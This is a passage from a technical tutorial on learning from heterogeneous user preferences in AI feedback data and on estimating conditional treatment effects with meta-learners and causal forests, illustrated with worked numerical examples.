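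Knowing something about the users helps. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to many overlapping groups at once, still with one comparison per user. For a group whose members share a favorite response, the distortion can approach 1, which means no loss. They tested their method by simulating one choice per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix.

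### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the worst case by making an assumption about tastes. They first show that, when differences in features are normally distributed, the pooled model gives less weight to users with strong preferences. If a user picks A with probability $p$, her weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the comparisons. The value of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.20 for a choice she makes 73% of the time and about 0.05 for one she makes 95% of the time.

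Their sign estimator finds the reward function that ranks the chosen response higher in as many individual comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gaps, instead of matching the choice rates. This works if tastes are symmetric around their mean, because the majority then chooses the response with the higher average utility. When responses A and B have the same average utility, the choices split evenly. If everyone's utility for A then rises by the same amount, A is chosen more than half the time.

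The sign estimator recovers the order of the responses by average utility, but not the size of the differences. It also fails in the 70/30 example, where tastes are lopsided and A wins 52.6% of the choices. It picks A, as the pooled model does.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, played by a language model using real people's survey responses. The angle between the estimated and true average weights on features fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the true average preference fell from 12% to 8% of pairs, even though the personas' tastes did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also includes a test on real feedback, in which the estimator predicted preferences better than the standard method.

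### Noise that looks like taste

Splitting users into groups does not make choice rates comparable, because some groups may choose less consistently than others. A user who values A above B by 1 unit picks A 73% of the time. Another user with the same gap but twice the noise picks it 62% of the time, since $\sigma(1/2)=0.62$. An analyst who fits a Bradley–Terry model to each user would wrongly conclude that the first user's gap is twice as large.

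Differences of opinion within a group have a similar effect:

| Group | Average gap | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Everyone prefers A by 1, with twice the noise | 1 | 62% |
| Half prefer A by 3, half prefer B by 1 | 1 | 61% |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

If experts choose detailed answers more consistently than novices choose short ones, experts may care more about detail, or they may read more carefully and so make less noisy choices. Extra noise moves a user's choice rate towards 50% but never past it, so an analyst can still tell which kind of answer she prefers. It also shrinks all her weights by the same factor, so the analyst can still estimate how much jargon she would accept in exchange for more detail.

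Noise can also change the pooled ranking even when nobody's tastes change. In the three-response example by Shirali and colleagues, where each response is equally common in the data, doubling everyone's noise reverses the order of two responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines which sources of disagreement an analyst can tell apart with each kind of feedback. It uses repeated judgments by the same annotator and the option to abstain, which a standard set of single choices lacks.

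### Two options or three

Perhaps an analyst could estimate the whole distribution of tastes instead of the average, including groups that nobody has labeled. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one choice between two responses per user is not enough to do this, even with infinitely many users.

In their model, a user's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with a list of personal weights $\beta$ (here a list, not the consistency parameter above). Suppose half the users have weights $\beta$ and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, $-\beta$. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two responses. Because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, the share choosing the first response is

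$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\beta \cdot d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every pair and every $\beta$. A divided population can therefore look indifferent on every pair at once. The same holds inside any larger population, where replacing two exactly opposed users with two indifferent ones leaves every choice rate unchanged. All the populations in the proof have the same average weights, zero, so what it rules out is learning the spread of tastes.

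Adding a third option makes it possible to tell indifferent users from divided ones. Suppose users choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, with length coded as −1, 0 and 1. If everyone is indifferent, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half the users have a weight of 2 on length and half have −2, the medium answer gets only 12% and the other two get 44% each. With weights of 1 and −1, the medium answer gets 24%. Its share therefore shows how divided the users are, even though choices between only the long and short answers would split evenly in all three cases.

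The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, has several conditions beyond the linear reward and the logistic choice rule:

- Each choice has at least three options.
- The options' features vary continuously over a range that includes zero. Length might meet this condition, but a feature that is either present or absent does not.
- Users' tastes are independent of the prompts and responses they see, which random assignment can ensure.
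- Extreme tastes are not too common. Most familiar distributions, such as the normal, satisfy this.

Even then, the analyst learns how common each set of weights is, but not which users have it. The weights also depend on noise as well as taste. If two users have the same tastes but one chooses twice as noisily, that user's weights are half as large.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on phrases describing personality, using three simulated types of user, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted users into types while training a model for each type. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposed types, but fell slightly for the third, from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the true types were known during training, the models reached between 71% and 77%. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in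 each choice, because picking one response out of three means preferring it to two others.

### What information about annotators buys

Anonymous pairwise data are not enough, in general, even to rank responses by average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous model of choice with at least two types of user and two responses. They then ask how much a developer gains by knowing who made which choices.

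Two choices linked to the same person are enough to show how much tastes vary. In the 70/30 example, a user who judges the pair twice, independently, has a 37% chance of picking A both times. If every user had the same 52.6% chance of picking A, this would happen only 28% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use the difference between these two probabilities to estimate the variance of users' reward gaps and correct the pooled fit for it.

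In their simulations, this correction moves the trained model closer to the one that maximizes the average reward. In the 70/30 example, however, applying it at the strength their theory suggests increases A's estimated lead from 0.10 to about 0.17, further from the true −0.2. The variance shows that some users feel strongly, but not that those users all prefer the same response.

In a much richer dataset, one person of every type judges every pair. If the types are equally common, the analyst can keep only the unanimous verdicts, because the odds that a panel unanimously prefers A rather than B depend on the sum of its members' reward gaps. For example, if seven of ten types prefer A by 1 and three prefer B by 3, the gaps sum to −2, so unanimous verdicts favor B by $e^{2}$, or about 7 to 1. This is the right answer, but the panel is unanimous in only about one in 10,000 comparisons.

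Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods that train the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. With more than three types, any such method that is guaranteed to find the best model for the average user must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average their predictions, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

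### Response times

Response times can reveal how strongly people feel without identifying them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. While a user compares A and B, her leaning moves up and down at random around a steady drift:

$$W(t) = v\,t + B(t)$$

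Here $v$ is how much more she values A than B, and $B(t)$ is random noise (Brownian motion). She chooses A if $W$ reaches the threshold $b$ first, and B if it reaches $-b$ first. She chooses A with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, so without the response times this is the Bradley–Terry model. From choices alone, we can estimate only the product of $b$ and $v$, which is another form of the confusion between noise and taste.

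Users with strong preferences reach a threshold sooner. In the 70/30 example, the minority would decide in about two thirds of the time the majority needs. Echenique and colleagues convert each choice and its time into an estimate of $v$, then average:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

where $z_i$ is +1 if user $i$ chose A and −1 if she chose B. The weight $w_b$ is large for quick decisions and close to zero for slow ones. If $b=1$, an indifferent user takes 1 unit of time on average. A decision after 0.25 units gets a weight of 3.0, one after 0.5 units a weight of 1.0, and one after 1 unit a weight of 0.16.

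Echenique and colleagues derive the weights so that the expected value of $z_i\,w_b(t_i)$ is exactly $v$ for any user's $v$. The mean over many users therefore approaches the population's average preference, −0.2 in the example, even if each user makes only one choice. A single user's estimate is mostly noise, so it can't be used to measure that user's value. An analyst could apply the method separately to experts and novices to estimate each group's average.

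The threshold can be unknown, because the method estimates it from the fastest responses. But all users must have the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. Otherwise, the estimate approaches the lowest threshold in the population and biases the average. The basic model also leaves out the time users spend reading before they start to decide. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a constant reading time, but reading times that differ between users are much harder to handle. This is a serious problem for AI responses, because they vary in length and experts may read them faster than novices.

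They tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, its estimate of the direction of the average preference was about 4° from the target, compared with about 6.5° for the standard method, a Bradley–Terry model. Response times helped, but the standard method was already close. Nobody has yet run the same test on AI responses, because standard preference datasets do not record response times.

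### Outcomes that have an order but no scale

Sometimes even a rating scale is unavailable. A conversation might end with the user thanking the assistant, rephrasing the question or giving up. A developer can rank these outcomes without knowing how many rephrased questions are as bad as one user giving up. The CATE requires subtracting one outcome from another, so it does not apply here.

Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, propose an effect that requires only a rule for comparing outcomes. Take two different users $i$ and $j$ with the same characteristics $x$, one of whom gets the treatment. In the simplest case without ties, the conditional preference-based treatment effect is the probability that the treated user has the better outcome:

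$$\text{CPTE}(x) = P\big(Y_i(1) \succ Y_j(0) \mid X_i = X_j = x\big)$$

A value above one half favors the treatment. One way to estimate it is to find treated and untreated users with similar characteristics, compare every treated user with every untreated one, and count the wins. If the rule returns the difference between two numerical outcomes instead of a win or a loss, the same formula gives the CATE.

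The definition compares two different people because nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but comparing different people can change the answer. Suppose three equally common types of user would rate a short answer 20, 40 and 60, and a detailed one 30, 50 and 10. Two of the three types prefer the detailed answer. But if we pick two users at random and compare one's rating of the detailed answer with the other's rating of the short one, the detailed answer wins in only three of the nine combinations of types, so the CPTE is 33%. Parnas and colleagues prove that comparing different people gives the same answer as comparing both outcomes for one person if the analyst conditions on every characteristic that affects which outcome is better. In the example, knowing the user's type would be enough. A side-by-side choice avoids the problem because the same user judges both answers.

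The CPTE also doesn't measure how large the wins are. Parnas and colleagues consider this an advantage when a few extreme outcomes dominate the average, as with a policy that slightly lowers most people's salaries and greatly raises a few. In the 70/30 example, the same property would lead to choosing A, which the majority prefers. No estimator can settle whether to serve most users or maximize average value, so the developer has to decide.

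Someone also has to supply the comparison rule. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) learns it from clinicians' choices between sets of symptoms in Parkinson's disease. Its method selects the comparisons expected to most reduce uncertainty about the treatment effect. On partly simulated data with 13 outcomes, it estimated the effect more accurately than existing methods that used the same number of comparisons.

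### Which feedback to collect

The best kind of feedback depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Goal | Feedback | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much a response is worth to a known group | Ratings of both responses by the same users | Some users spread their ratings more widely than others |
| Which response a known group tends to prefer | Choices between two responses | A strongly affected minority hardly shows |
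| Whether unlabeled groups have opposed tastes | Choices among three or more responses | The features may not vary enough |
| The average strength of preference among anonymous users | Choices between two responses, with response times | Reading speed and caution differ between users |

Ratings are the natural starting point for estimating a CATE because the differences between them can be averaged directly. Rescaling each user's ratings to the same spread removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also makes a user who barely cares about detail look like one who cares a great deal.

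A developer who already collects pairwise choices can also ask a random subset of users to rate both responses. If the response chosen more often has the lower average rating, a minority of users probably strongly prefer the other one, and the developer should not rely on choice rates for that comparison. Logging pseudonymous user IDs and how long users take to choose takes little extra work, and neither can be reconstructed later.

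## Estimating effects with meta-learners

If each user has rated only one kind of answer, the analyst has to predict how that user would have rated the other kind. A meta-learner is a method for turning these predictions into an estimate of the CATE. It works with almost any prediction model, called the base learner, such as a linear regression, a neural network or a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

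Let $W$ be 1 if a user saw the detailed answer and 0 if she saw the short one, and let $Y$ be her rating. The recipes draw on these quantities for users with characteristics $x$:

- $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$, the average ratings of the detailed and the short answer
- $e(x)$, the propensity, here the chance of seeing the detailed answer
- $m(x)=e(x)\mu_1(x)+(1-e(x))\mu_0(x)$, the average rating over both kinds of answer

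A hat marks an estimate. We can compare the meta-learners for a user whose predicted ratings are 70 for the detailed answer and 62 for the short one. Her propensity is one half, so $\hat m$ is 66. She saw the detailed answer and rated it 80.

### One model or two

The S-learner (S for "single") fits one model to all the ratings, with the kind of answer as one input among many. The analyst then predicts every user's rating twice, once with that input set to detailed and once with it set to short, and subtracts:

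$$\hat\tau_S(x)=\hat\mu(x,1)-\hat\mu(x,0)$$

Pooling the data helps when the same things drive ratings of both kinds of answer. But a random forest or a penalized regression can leave out the kind of answer if other inputs predict ratings better, which shrinks the estimated effects toward zero. Künzel and colleagues saw this in data on 501 people from an experiment on doorstep conversations meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The original study found an average effect of 0.22 on a tolerance scale, with a standard error of 0.07. The S-learner's average was much lower, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. Its trees split mostly on people's earlier attitudes, which predicted their later ones very well.

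The T-learner (T for "two") avoids this by fitting one model to the ratings of detailed answers and another to the ratings of short ones:

$$\hat\tau_T(x)=\hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x)$$

For the example user, this gives 70 − 62 = 8. But the two models make separate errors, and after subtraction any difference between those errors looks like an effect. In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) simulated a treatment with no effect on anyone. The outcome depended on one characteristic in a complicated way, and 90% of units on one side of that characteristic's range received the treatment, compared with 10% on the other. The model for treated units was too smooth where treated units were scarce, and the model for untreated units was too wiggly where untreated units were scarce, so the difference between the two curves showed effects that did not exist.

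Regularization, the penalty that keeps models simple, can cause the same problem. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, point out that shrinking each model's coefficients towards zero separately can push the difference between the two models away from zero. This is worst when the two groups differ in size.

### Imputing the missing half

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for unbalanced groups. Suppose only 1% of users see a new style of detailed answer. The analyst can fit a rich model to the ratings of short answers but only a crude one to the ratings of detailed answers, and the T-learner's estimate contains all the crude model's errors. The X-learner relies on the crude model as little as possible:

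1. Fit $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ as in the T-learner.
2. Impute an effect for every user, by combining her actual rating with the predicted rating of the answer she did not see. This is $Y-\hat\mu_0(X)$ if she saw the detailed answer and $\hat\mu_1(X)-Y$ if she saw the short one.
3. Regress the imputed effects on user characteristics, separately in the two groups. This gives $\hat\tau_1(x)$ from users who saw the detailed answer and $\hat\tau_0(x)$ from the others.
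4. Combine the two, usually with the propensity as the weight:

$$\hat\tau_X(x)=\hat e(x)\,\hat\tau_0(x)+(1-\hat e(x))\,\hat\tau_1(x)$$

The example user's imputed effect is 80 − 62 = 18. If detailed answers go to 1% of users, the users who saw them get 99% of the weight, because their missing ratings come from the well-estimated model. The regression in step 3 can also be much simpler than the models in step 1, which helps if ratings depend on many things but the effect of detail depends on only a few.

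In a simulation by Künzel and colleagues with 1% of units treated, the X-learner was much more accurate than the S- and T-learners. They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 38,218 registered voters received a mailing that threatened to tell their neighbors whether they had voted, while 191,243 received nothing. With that much data and only seven characteristics per voter, the choice of meta-learner hardly mattered, and the S- and T-learners' estimates had a correlation of 0.99. In smaller simulated samples based on the experiment, the X-learner did best and the T-learner worst.

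### Correcting predictions with the propensity

The X-learner's estimate still includes part of any error in the predicted ratings. Suppose users like the one in the example rate detailed answers 76 on average, not the predicted 70, so the true effect is 14. The T-learner estimates 8. The X-learner's imputed effects average 14 among users who saw the detailed answer and 8 among those who saw the short one, so its estimate is 11.

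The doubly robust (DR) learner removes the remaining error by adding a correction to the T-learner's estimate. It calculates a pseudo-outcome for each user, a number whose average among similar users is the CATE:

$$\hat\varphi=\hat\mu_1(X)-\hat\mu_0(X)+\frac{W-\hat e(X)}{\hat e(X)\,(1-\hat e(X))}\,\big(Y-\hat\mu_W(X)\big)$$

The last factor is the gap between the user's rating and the predicted rating of the answer she saw. The fraction gives more weight to users who saw an answer they were unlikely to see. The example user's pseudo-outcome is 8 + 2 × (80 − 70) = 28. A final regression of the pseudo-outcomes on user characteristics gives the estimated CATE.

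The R-learner, which Nie and Wager named after the statistician Peter Robinson, starts from a different equation:

$$Y-m(X)=\big(W-e(X)\big)\,\tau(X)+\varepsilon$$

The left side is how far a rating differs from what the analyst would expect without knowing which answer the user saw. On the right, $W-e(X)$ is how far the assignment differs from its expected value, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The analyst estimates $m$ and $e$, then looks for the effect function that minimizes

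$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)-\big(W_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)\,\tau(X_i)\Big]^2$$

plus a penalty for complexity. This separates two tasks that other recipes mix together. Subtracting $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ removes confounding by the recorded characteristics, and the model for $\tau$ only has to describe how the effect varies. The R-learner also has a pseudo-outcome, $(Y-\hat m)/(W-\hat e)$, and minimizing the loss amounts to regressing it on user characteristics with weights $(W-\hat e)^2$. For the example user it is (80 − 66)/0.5 = 28. When the propensity is one half, the R- and DR-learners' pseudo-outcomes are the same for every user.

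### Noisy for one user, right on average

If the predictions are correct for users like her, this user rated the detailed answer 10 points above their average, perhaps because she is a generous rater or was in a good mood. The formula doubles this deviation and adds it to the effect of 8, so her pseudo-outcome of 28 does not mean that detail is worth 28 points to her. A similar user who rated the detailed answer 60 would get 8 − 20 = −12. These deviations cancel out across users, which leaves 8. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 around their predictions, pseudo-outcomes have a standard deviation of 40, and it takes 400 similar users to estimate their average effect with a standard error of 2 points.

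The average is also correct when the predictions are wrong. If users really rate detailed answers 76, the pseudo-outcomes average 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 among users who saw the detailed answer and 8 among those who saw the short one. The groups are equally large, so the overall average is 14, which is the true effect.

Good predictions still matter because they reduce noise. An analyst could leave them out and use $Y(W-e)/(e(1-e))$, which also averages to the CATE. This formula would give 160 for the example user and −124 for a user who rated the short answer 62. In Kennedy's simulation of a treatment with no effect, including the predictions cut the variance of the estimates by a factor of nearly 20.

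If the analyst has to estimate the propensity as well, the errors multiply. Suppose that 60% of these users saw the detailed answer but the analyst assumes 50%, and also predicts 70 instead of 76. The DR-learner's average is then 15.2, an error of 1.2 points compared with the T-learner's 6. Kennedy proves a general version of this result:

$$\text{error}(\hat\tau_{DR})\;\lesssim\;\text{error}(\text{oracle})+\text{error}(\hat e)\times\big[\text{error}(\hat\mu_1)+\text{error}(\hat\mu_0)\big]$$

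The errors are mean squared errors, and $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The oracle is an imaginary analyst who knows both ratings for every user and runs the same final regression. The last term is zero if either the propensity or the predicted ratings are correct.

The R-learner is slightly more sensitive to errors in the propensities. Even with a perfect $\hat m$, assuming a propensity of 50% when the true value is 60% shrinks the estimate of a constant effect to 96% of its true size. The shortfall grows with the square of the propensity error, so small errors do little harm.

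### When one kind of answer is rare

Dividing by small propensities makes the DR-learner unstable. If the example user had a 5% chance of seeing the detailed answer, her pseudo-outcome would be 8 + 10/0.05 = 208. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) proves that the variance of these pseudo-outcomes grows without limit as overlap disappears.

The R-learner's weights prevent this. At the same propensity, a user who saw the short answer and rated it 72 has a pseudo-outcome of −192 but a weight of only 0.0025, while a user who saw the detailed answer has a weight of 0.9. Nie and Wager also tested a U-learner, which uses the same pseudo-outcomes without the weights, and found it unstable.

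However, because of these weights, heavy regularization pulls the R-learner towards an average effect in which users with good overlap count most, as Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation*. Suppose that experts in the running example see detailed answers half the time and novices only 5% of the time. An R-learner regularized so heavily that it estimates a single effect for everybody would give about +7.6, although the true average is zero. Melnychuk and colleagues instead regularize more strongly where overlap is poor. In their tests on simulated and partly simulated data, this gave better estimates under low overlap than regularizing equally everywhere.

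### Cross-fitting

The correction in the R- and DR-learners uses the gap between a rating and its prediction. If the model was trained on that rating, the gap is too small. In the extreme case, a model that has memorized the example user's rating predicts 80 for her, so the correction is zero and her DR pseudo-outcome is 18 instead of 28.

Cross-fitting solves this by predicting each user's rating from other users' data. The analyst divides users into groups called folds, typically 5 or 10. For each fold, the analyst fits $\hat\mu_1$, $\hat\mu_0$, $\hat e$ and $\hat m$ on all the other folds, then uses the fitted models to calculate pseudo-outcomes for the users in that fold. Every user still contributes to the final regression. Kennedy's version splits the data into three parts, using one for the propensity, one for the predicted ratings and one for the final regression. It then rotates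 the roles of the three parts and averages the results.

When the data are ratings of AI responses, all of one person's ratings must go in the same fold. The sample that Chen and colleagues drew from PRISM has 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 people, or about 21 each. If the analyst split these ratings at random, a flexible model could identify a generous rater from her characteristics and predict her remaining ratings with misleading accuracy. The analyst should also cluster standard errors by person, since 21 ratings from one expert provide less information about experts in general than one rating each from 21 experts.

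### Adapting the recipes to response feedback

When the system assigns answers at random, the analyst should use the known propensity instead of estimating it. This makes the product term in Kennedy's bound zero, and even poor predictions do not bias the pseudo-outcomes. The same applies to the logging method of Athey and colleagues, where the recorded ratio $k$ gives a propensity for each mixed pair. That propensity is $1/(1+k)$ if the user saw the detailed response and $k/(1+k)$ if she saw the short one.

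If each user rates both answers, the analyst doesn't need to impute anything and can regress the difference between each user's two ratings on the user's characteristics, as the oracle would. Taking the difference also removes variation in how generously users rate. In the running example, if generosity has a standard deviation of 15 points across users and the predictions do not capture it, the pseudo-outcomes have a standard deviation of about 50, compared with about 30 for the differences.

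When the outcome is binary, such as thumbs up or down, the CATE is a difference between two probabilities. The R-learner's equation still holds, as Nie and Wager note, but individual pseudo-outcomes can fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. For example, if the predicted chance of a thumbs up is 0.70 for the detailed answer and 0.62 for the other, a thumbs down for the detailed answer gives 0.08 − 2 × 0.70 = −1.32. *Combining T-learning and DR-learning* (2024) lists such values among the causes of instability and proposes an estimator that avoids them.

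Whether an effect differs between users also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose detail adds 1 to everyone's log-odds of giving a thumbs up. A user who approves of 50% of the short answers then approves of 73% of the detailed ones, a gain of 23 points, while a user who starts at 90% gains only 6 points. Ge and Díaz (2026), in *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios*, warn that a logistic regression without interactions, a common S-learner, forces the effect on log-odds to be the same for everyone. Its output would therefore show a constant effect even if the true effect varied.

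Ge and Díaz derive pseudo-outcomes for log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures reward. These pseudo-outcomes are less robust than the usual ones, because errors in the predicted probabilities can bias them even when the propensity is correct. Randomly assigning the answers therefore does not make up for a poor prediction model on this scale.

**Embeddings.** An analyst can represent a user's prompt and history with embeddings and use a neural network as the base learner. The history must end before the response, since the user's later messages may be reactions to it. The embedding of the response itself should not be included in $x$, because it would violate overlap.

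The analyst can use the full embeddings to predict ratings, then regress the pseudo-outcomes on expertise alone. This estimates the CATE for experts and novices with less noise than a simple comparison of means.

**Many features at once.** Nie and Wager extend the R-learner to several treatments by making $W$, $e$ and $\tau$ lists of numbers. With detail and jargon as the two features, the loss becomes

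$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i-\hat m(X_i)-\sum_{j}\big(W_{ij}-\hat e_j(X_i)\big)\,\tau_j(X_i)\Big]^2$$

where $j$ runs over the features. Nie and Wager propose this for treatments of which each person receives at most one. When features can occur together, the formula assumes that their effects add up, unless the analyst includes combinations as extra features. If detail and jargon vary separately in the data, it can recover experts' +6 for detail and +10 for jargon instead of the combined +12.

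### Side-by-side choices

Choices between a detailed and a short answer need even less machinery. Let $L$ be 1 if the user picks the answer on the left and 0 otherwise. Let $W$ be +1 if the detailed answer is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, with a coin flip deciding the position. The expected value of $W$ is then zero. If users do not favor either side, the expected value of $L$ is one half, and the R-learner minimizes the sum of

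$$\big[(L-\tfrac12)-W\,\tau(X)\big]^2=\big[W(L-\tfrac12)-\tau(X)\big]^2$$

The two sides of the equation are equal because $W^2=1$. The quantity $W(L-\frac12)$ is $+\frac12$ if the user chose the detailed answer and $-\frac12$ if she chose the short one, wherever it appeared. The task therefore reduces to regressing the choice on user characteristics. In the running example, experts choose the detailed answer 66% of the time and novices 39%, so the regression gives +0.16 and −0.11. A tendency to favor one position adds noise but no bias, because the coin flip averages it out.

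With several features, the analyst can fit a logistic regression in which the chance of choosing the left answer is

$$P(L=1\mid d,x)=\sigma\big(d\cdot\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $d$ lists the differences in features between the left and the right answer. User characteristics appear only inside $\tau(x)$, multiplied by these differences, because anything that makes a user like both answers more by the same amount cancels out. Without these products, the model is an ordinary reward model with the same weights for every user.

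As with the mixed pairs in logged data, the shortcut works only if different users see comparable pairs. If they don't, the analyst has to adjust for the differences. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt as a possible confounder and recommends double machine learning, a family of methods that corrects predictions in the same way as the R- and DR-learners. The analyst then needs either the logged probabilities that the system showed each pair to each user or a model that estimates them.

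### Choosing a learner

| Learner | Suits | How failure shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| S | Effects that are small or nearly the same for everyone | Estimates cluster near zero although the difference in mean ratings is clearly not zero |
| T | Many ratings of both kinds of answer, liked for quite different reasons | Estimates vary widely and change a lot when the analyst refits the models |
| X | One kind of answer is rare, or the effect is simpler than the ratings | The effects imputed from the two groups disagree |
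| R | Assignment depends on recorded characteristics | Effects for users with poor overlap look like those of users with good overlap |
| DR | Confounded assignment with good overlap, or known propensities | A few users with huge pseudo-outcomes determine the result |

Simulations broadly support this division. Nie and Wager found that the R-learner did best in their two cases with strong confounding, and the T-learner did best where the two potential outcomes had nothing in common. In a simulated randomized trial, every meta-learner did reasonably well. Künzel and colleagues found that no meta-learner was best overall, but the X-learner was never the worst. In *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025), the R-learner was the most accurate meta-learner when effects were linear, and the S- and X-learners were the most accurate when effects changed in steps or curves. *Hybrid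 Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) reports that sharing a neural network's weights between treated and untreated groups, a compromise between the S- and T-learners, helps only when the effect is small.

With few users, the choice of meta-learner matters less than keeping the effect model simple. If 100 users in the running example give one rating each, the estimated gap between experts and novices has a standard error of about 8 points, just small enough to detect the true gap of 20. A model that also splits users by age and language will mostly fit noise. For small datasets, Künzel and colleagues suggest the X-learner with Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, unless the analyst expects the effect to be mostly zero.

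Rankings from simulations may not carry over to real data. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared five meta-learners, each with three base learners, and several specialized methods on 112 partly simulated datasets and five real ones. On the simulated data, where the true effects are known, the X- and T-learners with XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, ranked highest. On the real data, where methods were judged by measures such as the observed effect among the users with the highest predicted effects, the S-learner with XGBoost came first, followed by R- and DR-learners. No method was in the top three on both lists. The real datasets came from marketing, retail and health, so nobody knows whether the same order would hold for ratings of AI responses.

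An analyst can instead compare candidates by calculating the R-learner's loss on users held out from training. Nie and Wager did this with data from a study of phone calls urging people to vote, adding an artificial effect so that they knew the right answer. They estimated $m$ and $e$ with boosting, the approach behind XGBoost, and then fitted the effect twice, once with boosting and once with the lasso, a penalized linear regression. On the held-out data, the lasso's loss was 0.1781 and boosting's was 0.1783, but boosting's squared error in the effect itself was 2.6 times as large as the lasso's. Noise in people's behavior makes up nearly all of the loss and is the same for both models, so even a small difference in loss can matter if it persists in fresh data.

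## Estimating effects with causal forests

Unlike a meta-learner, a causal forest changes the prediction model itself so that it groups users by how much the treatment affects them rather than by how they rate. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) proposed the method. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) developed the version in the free software package grf.

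### How a causal tree splits

A decision tree divides users in two by one characteristic, then divides each part again, until only small groups, or leaves, remain. An ordinary regression tree picks the split that best separates high ratings from low ones. A causal tree compares effects instead. In each candidate group, the estimated effect $\hat\tau$ is the mean rating of the detailed answer minus the mean rating of the short one. The algorithm looks for the split with the highest score

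$$\Delta=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n^2}\,(\hat\tau_1-\hat\tau_2)^2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of users in the two new groups and $n$ is their total. The first factor favors groups of similar size.

Suppose that experts and novices in the running example both rate the short answer 50 on average, and that half of each group are generous raters, who give every answer 20 points more than the others do. The table compares two possible splits. The ordinary score uses the same formula, applied to mean ratings.

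| Split by | Gap in mean rating | Ordinary score | Gap in effect | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 10 | 24 | 20 | 96 |
| Generosity | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary tree would split by generosity, which doesn't predict who benefits from detail, whereas a causal tree would split by expertise, which separates the effects of +12 and −8. The causal tree's score of 96 is the variance in individual effects that expertise explains.

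Recalculating the effects for every possible split is slow, so Athey, Tibshirani and Wager use an approximation. For each user in the group to be split, the algorithm calculates

$$\rho_i=\frac{W_i-\bar W}{\text{Var}(W)}\,\big[Y_i-\bar Y-(W_i-\bar W)\,\hat\tau\big]$$

with the means, the variance and $\hat\tau$ taken from that group. It then runs an ordinary regression split on $\rho$. In the example, $\rho$ is $2(Y-50)$ for users who saw the detailed answer and $-2(Y-50)$ for the others. A generous user rates 10 points above the average, which adds 20 to $\rho$ if she saw the detailed answer and subtracts 20 if she saw the short one. Generosity therefore cancels out, while $\rho$ averages +12 among experts and −8 among novices.

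### Honest trees

A search over many splits will find differences that don't exist. Suppose the true effect is the same for all 40 experts in a study, and 20 recorded characteristics, each dividing the experts into equal halves, are unrelated to it. Rating noise alone gives the estimated gap between two halves a standard error of about 13 points, and the largest of the 20 gaps will typically be about 27 points. If the same ratings are used both to choose the split and to estimate the effects, this gap will appear to be real.

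Wager and Athey therefore require trees to be honest, meaning that a tree uses each rating either to place splits or to estimate effects, but not both. They grow each tree as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data and divide it into two halves.
2. Choose the splits with the ratings in one half.
3. Drop the users from the other half into the finished tree, and estimate the effect in each leaf from their ratings alone.

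In the example, the average gap among 40 new experts would be zero, give or take the same 13 points. Each tree divides its data differently, so across the forest every rating is used both to choose splits and to estimate effects. Wager and Athey also describe propensity trees, whose splits are chosen only to predict who received the treatment. These trees are honest without dividing the data and protect better against confounding, but their splits aren't chosen to find differences in effect.

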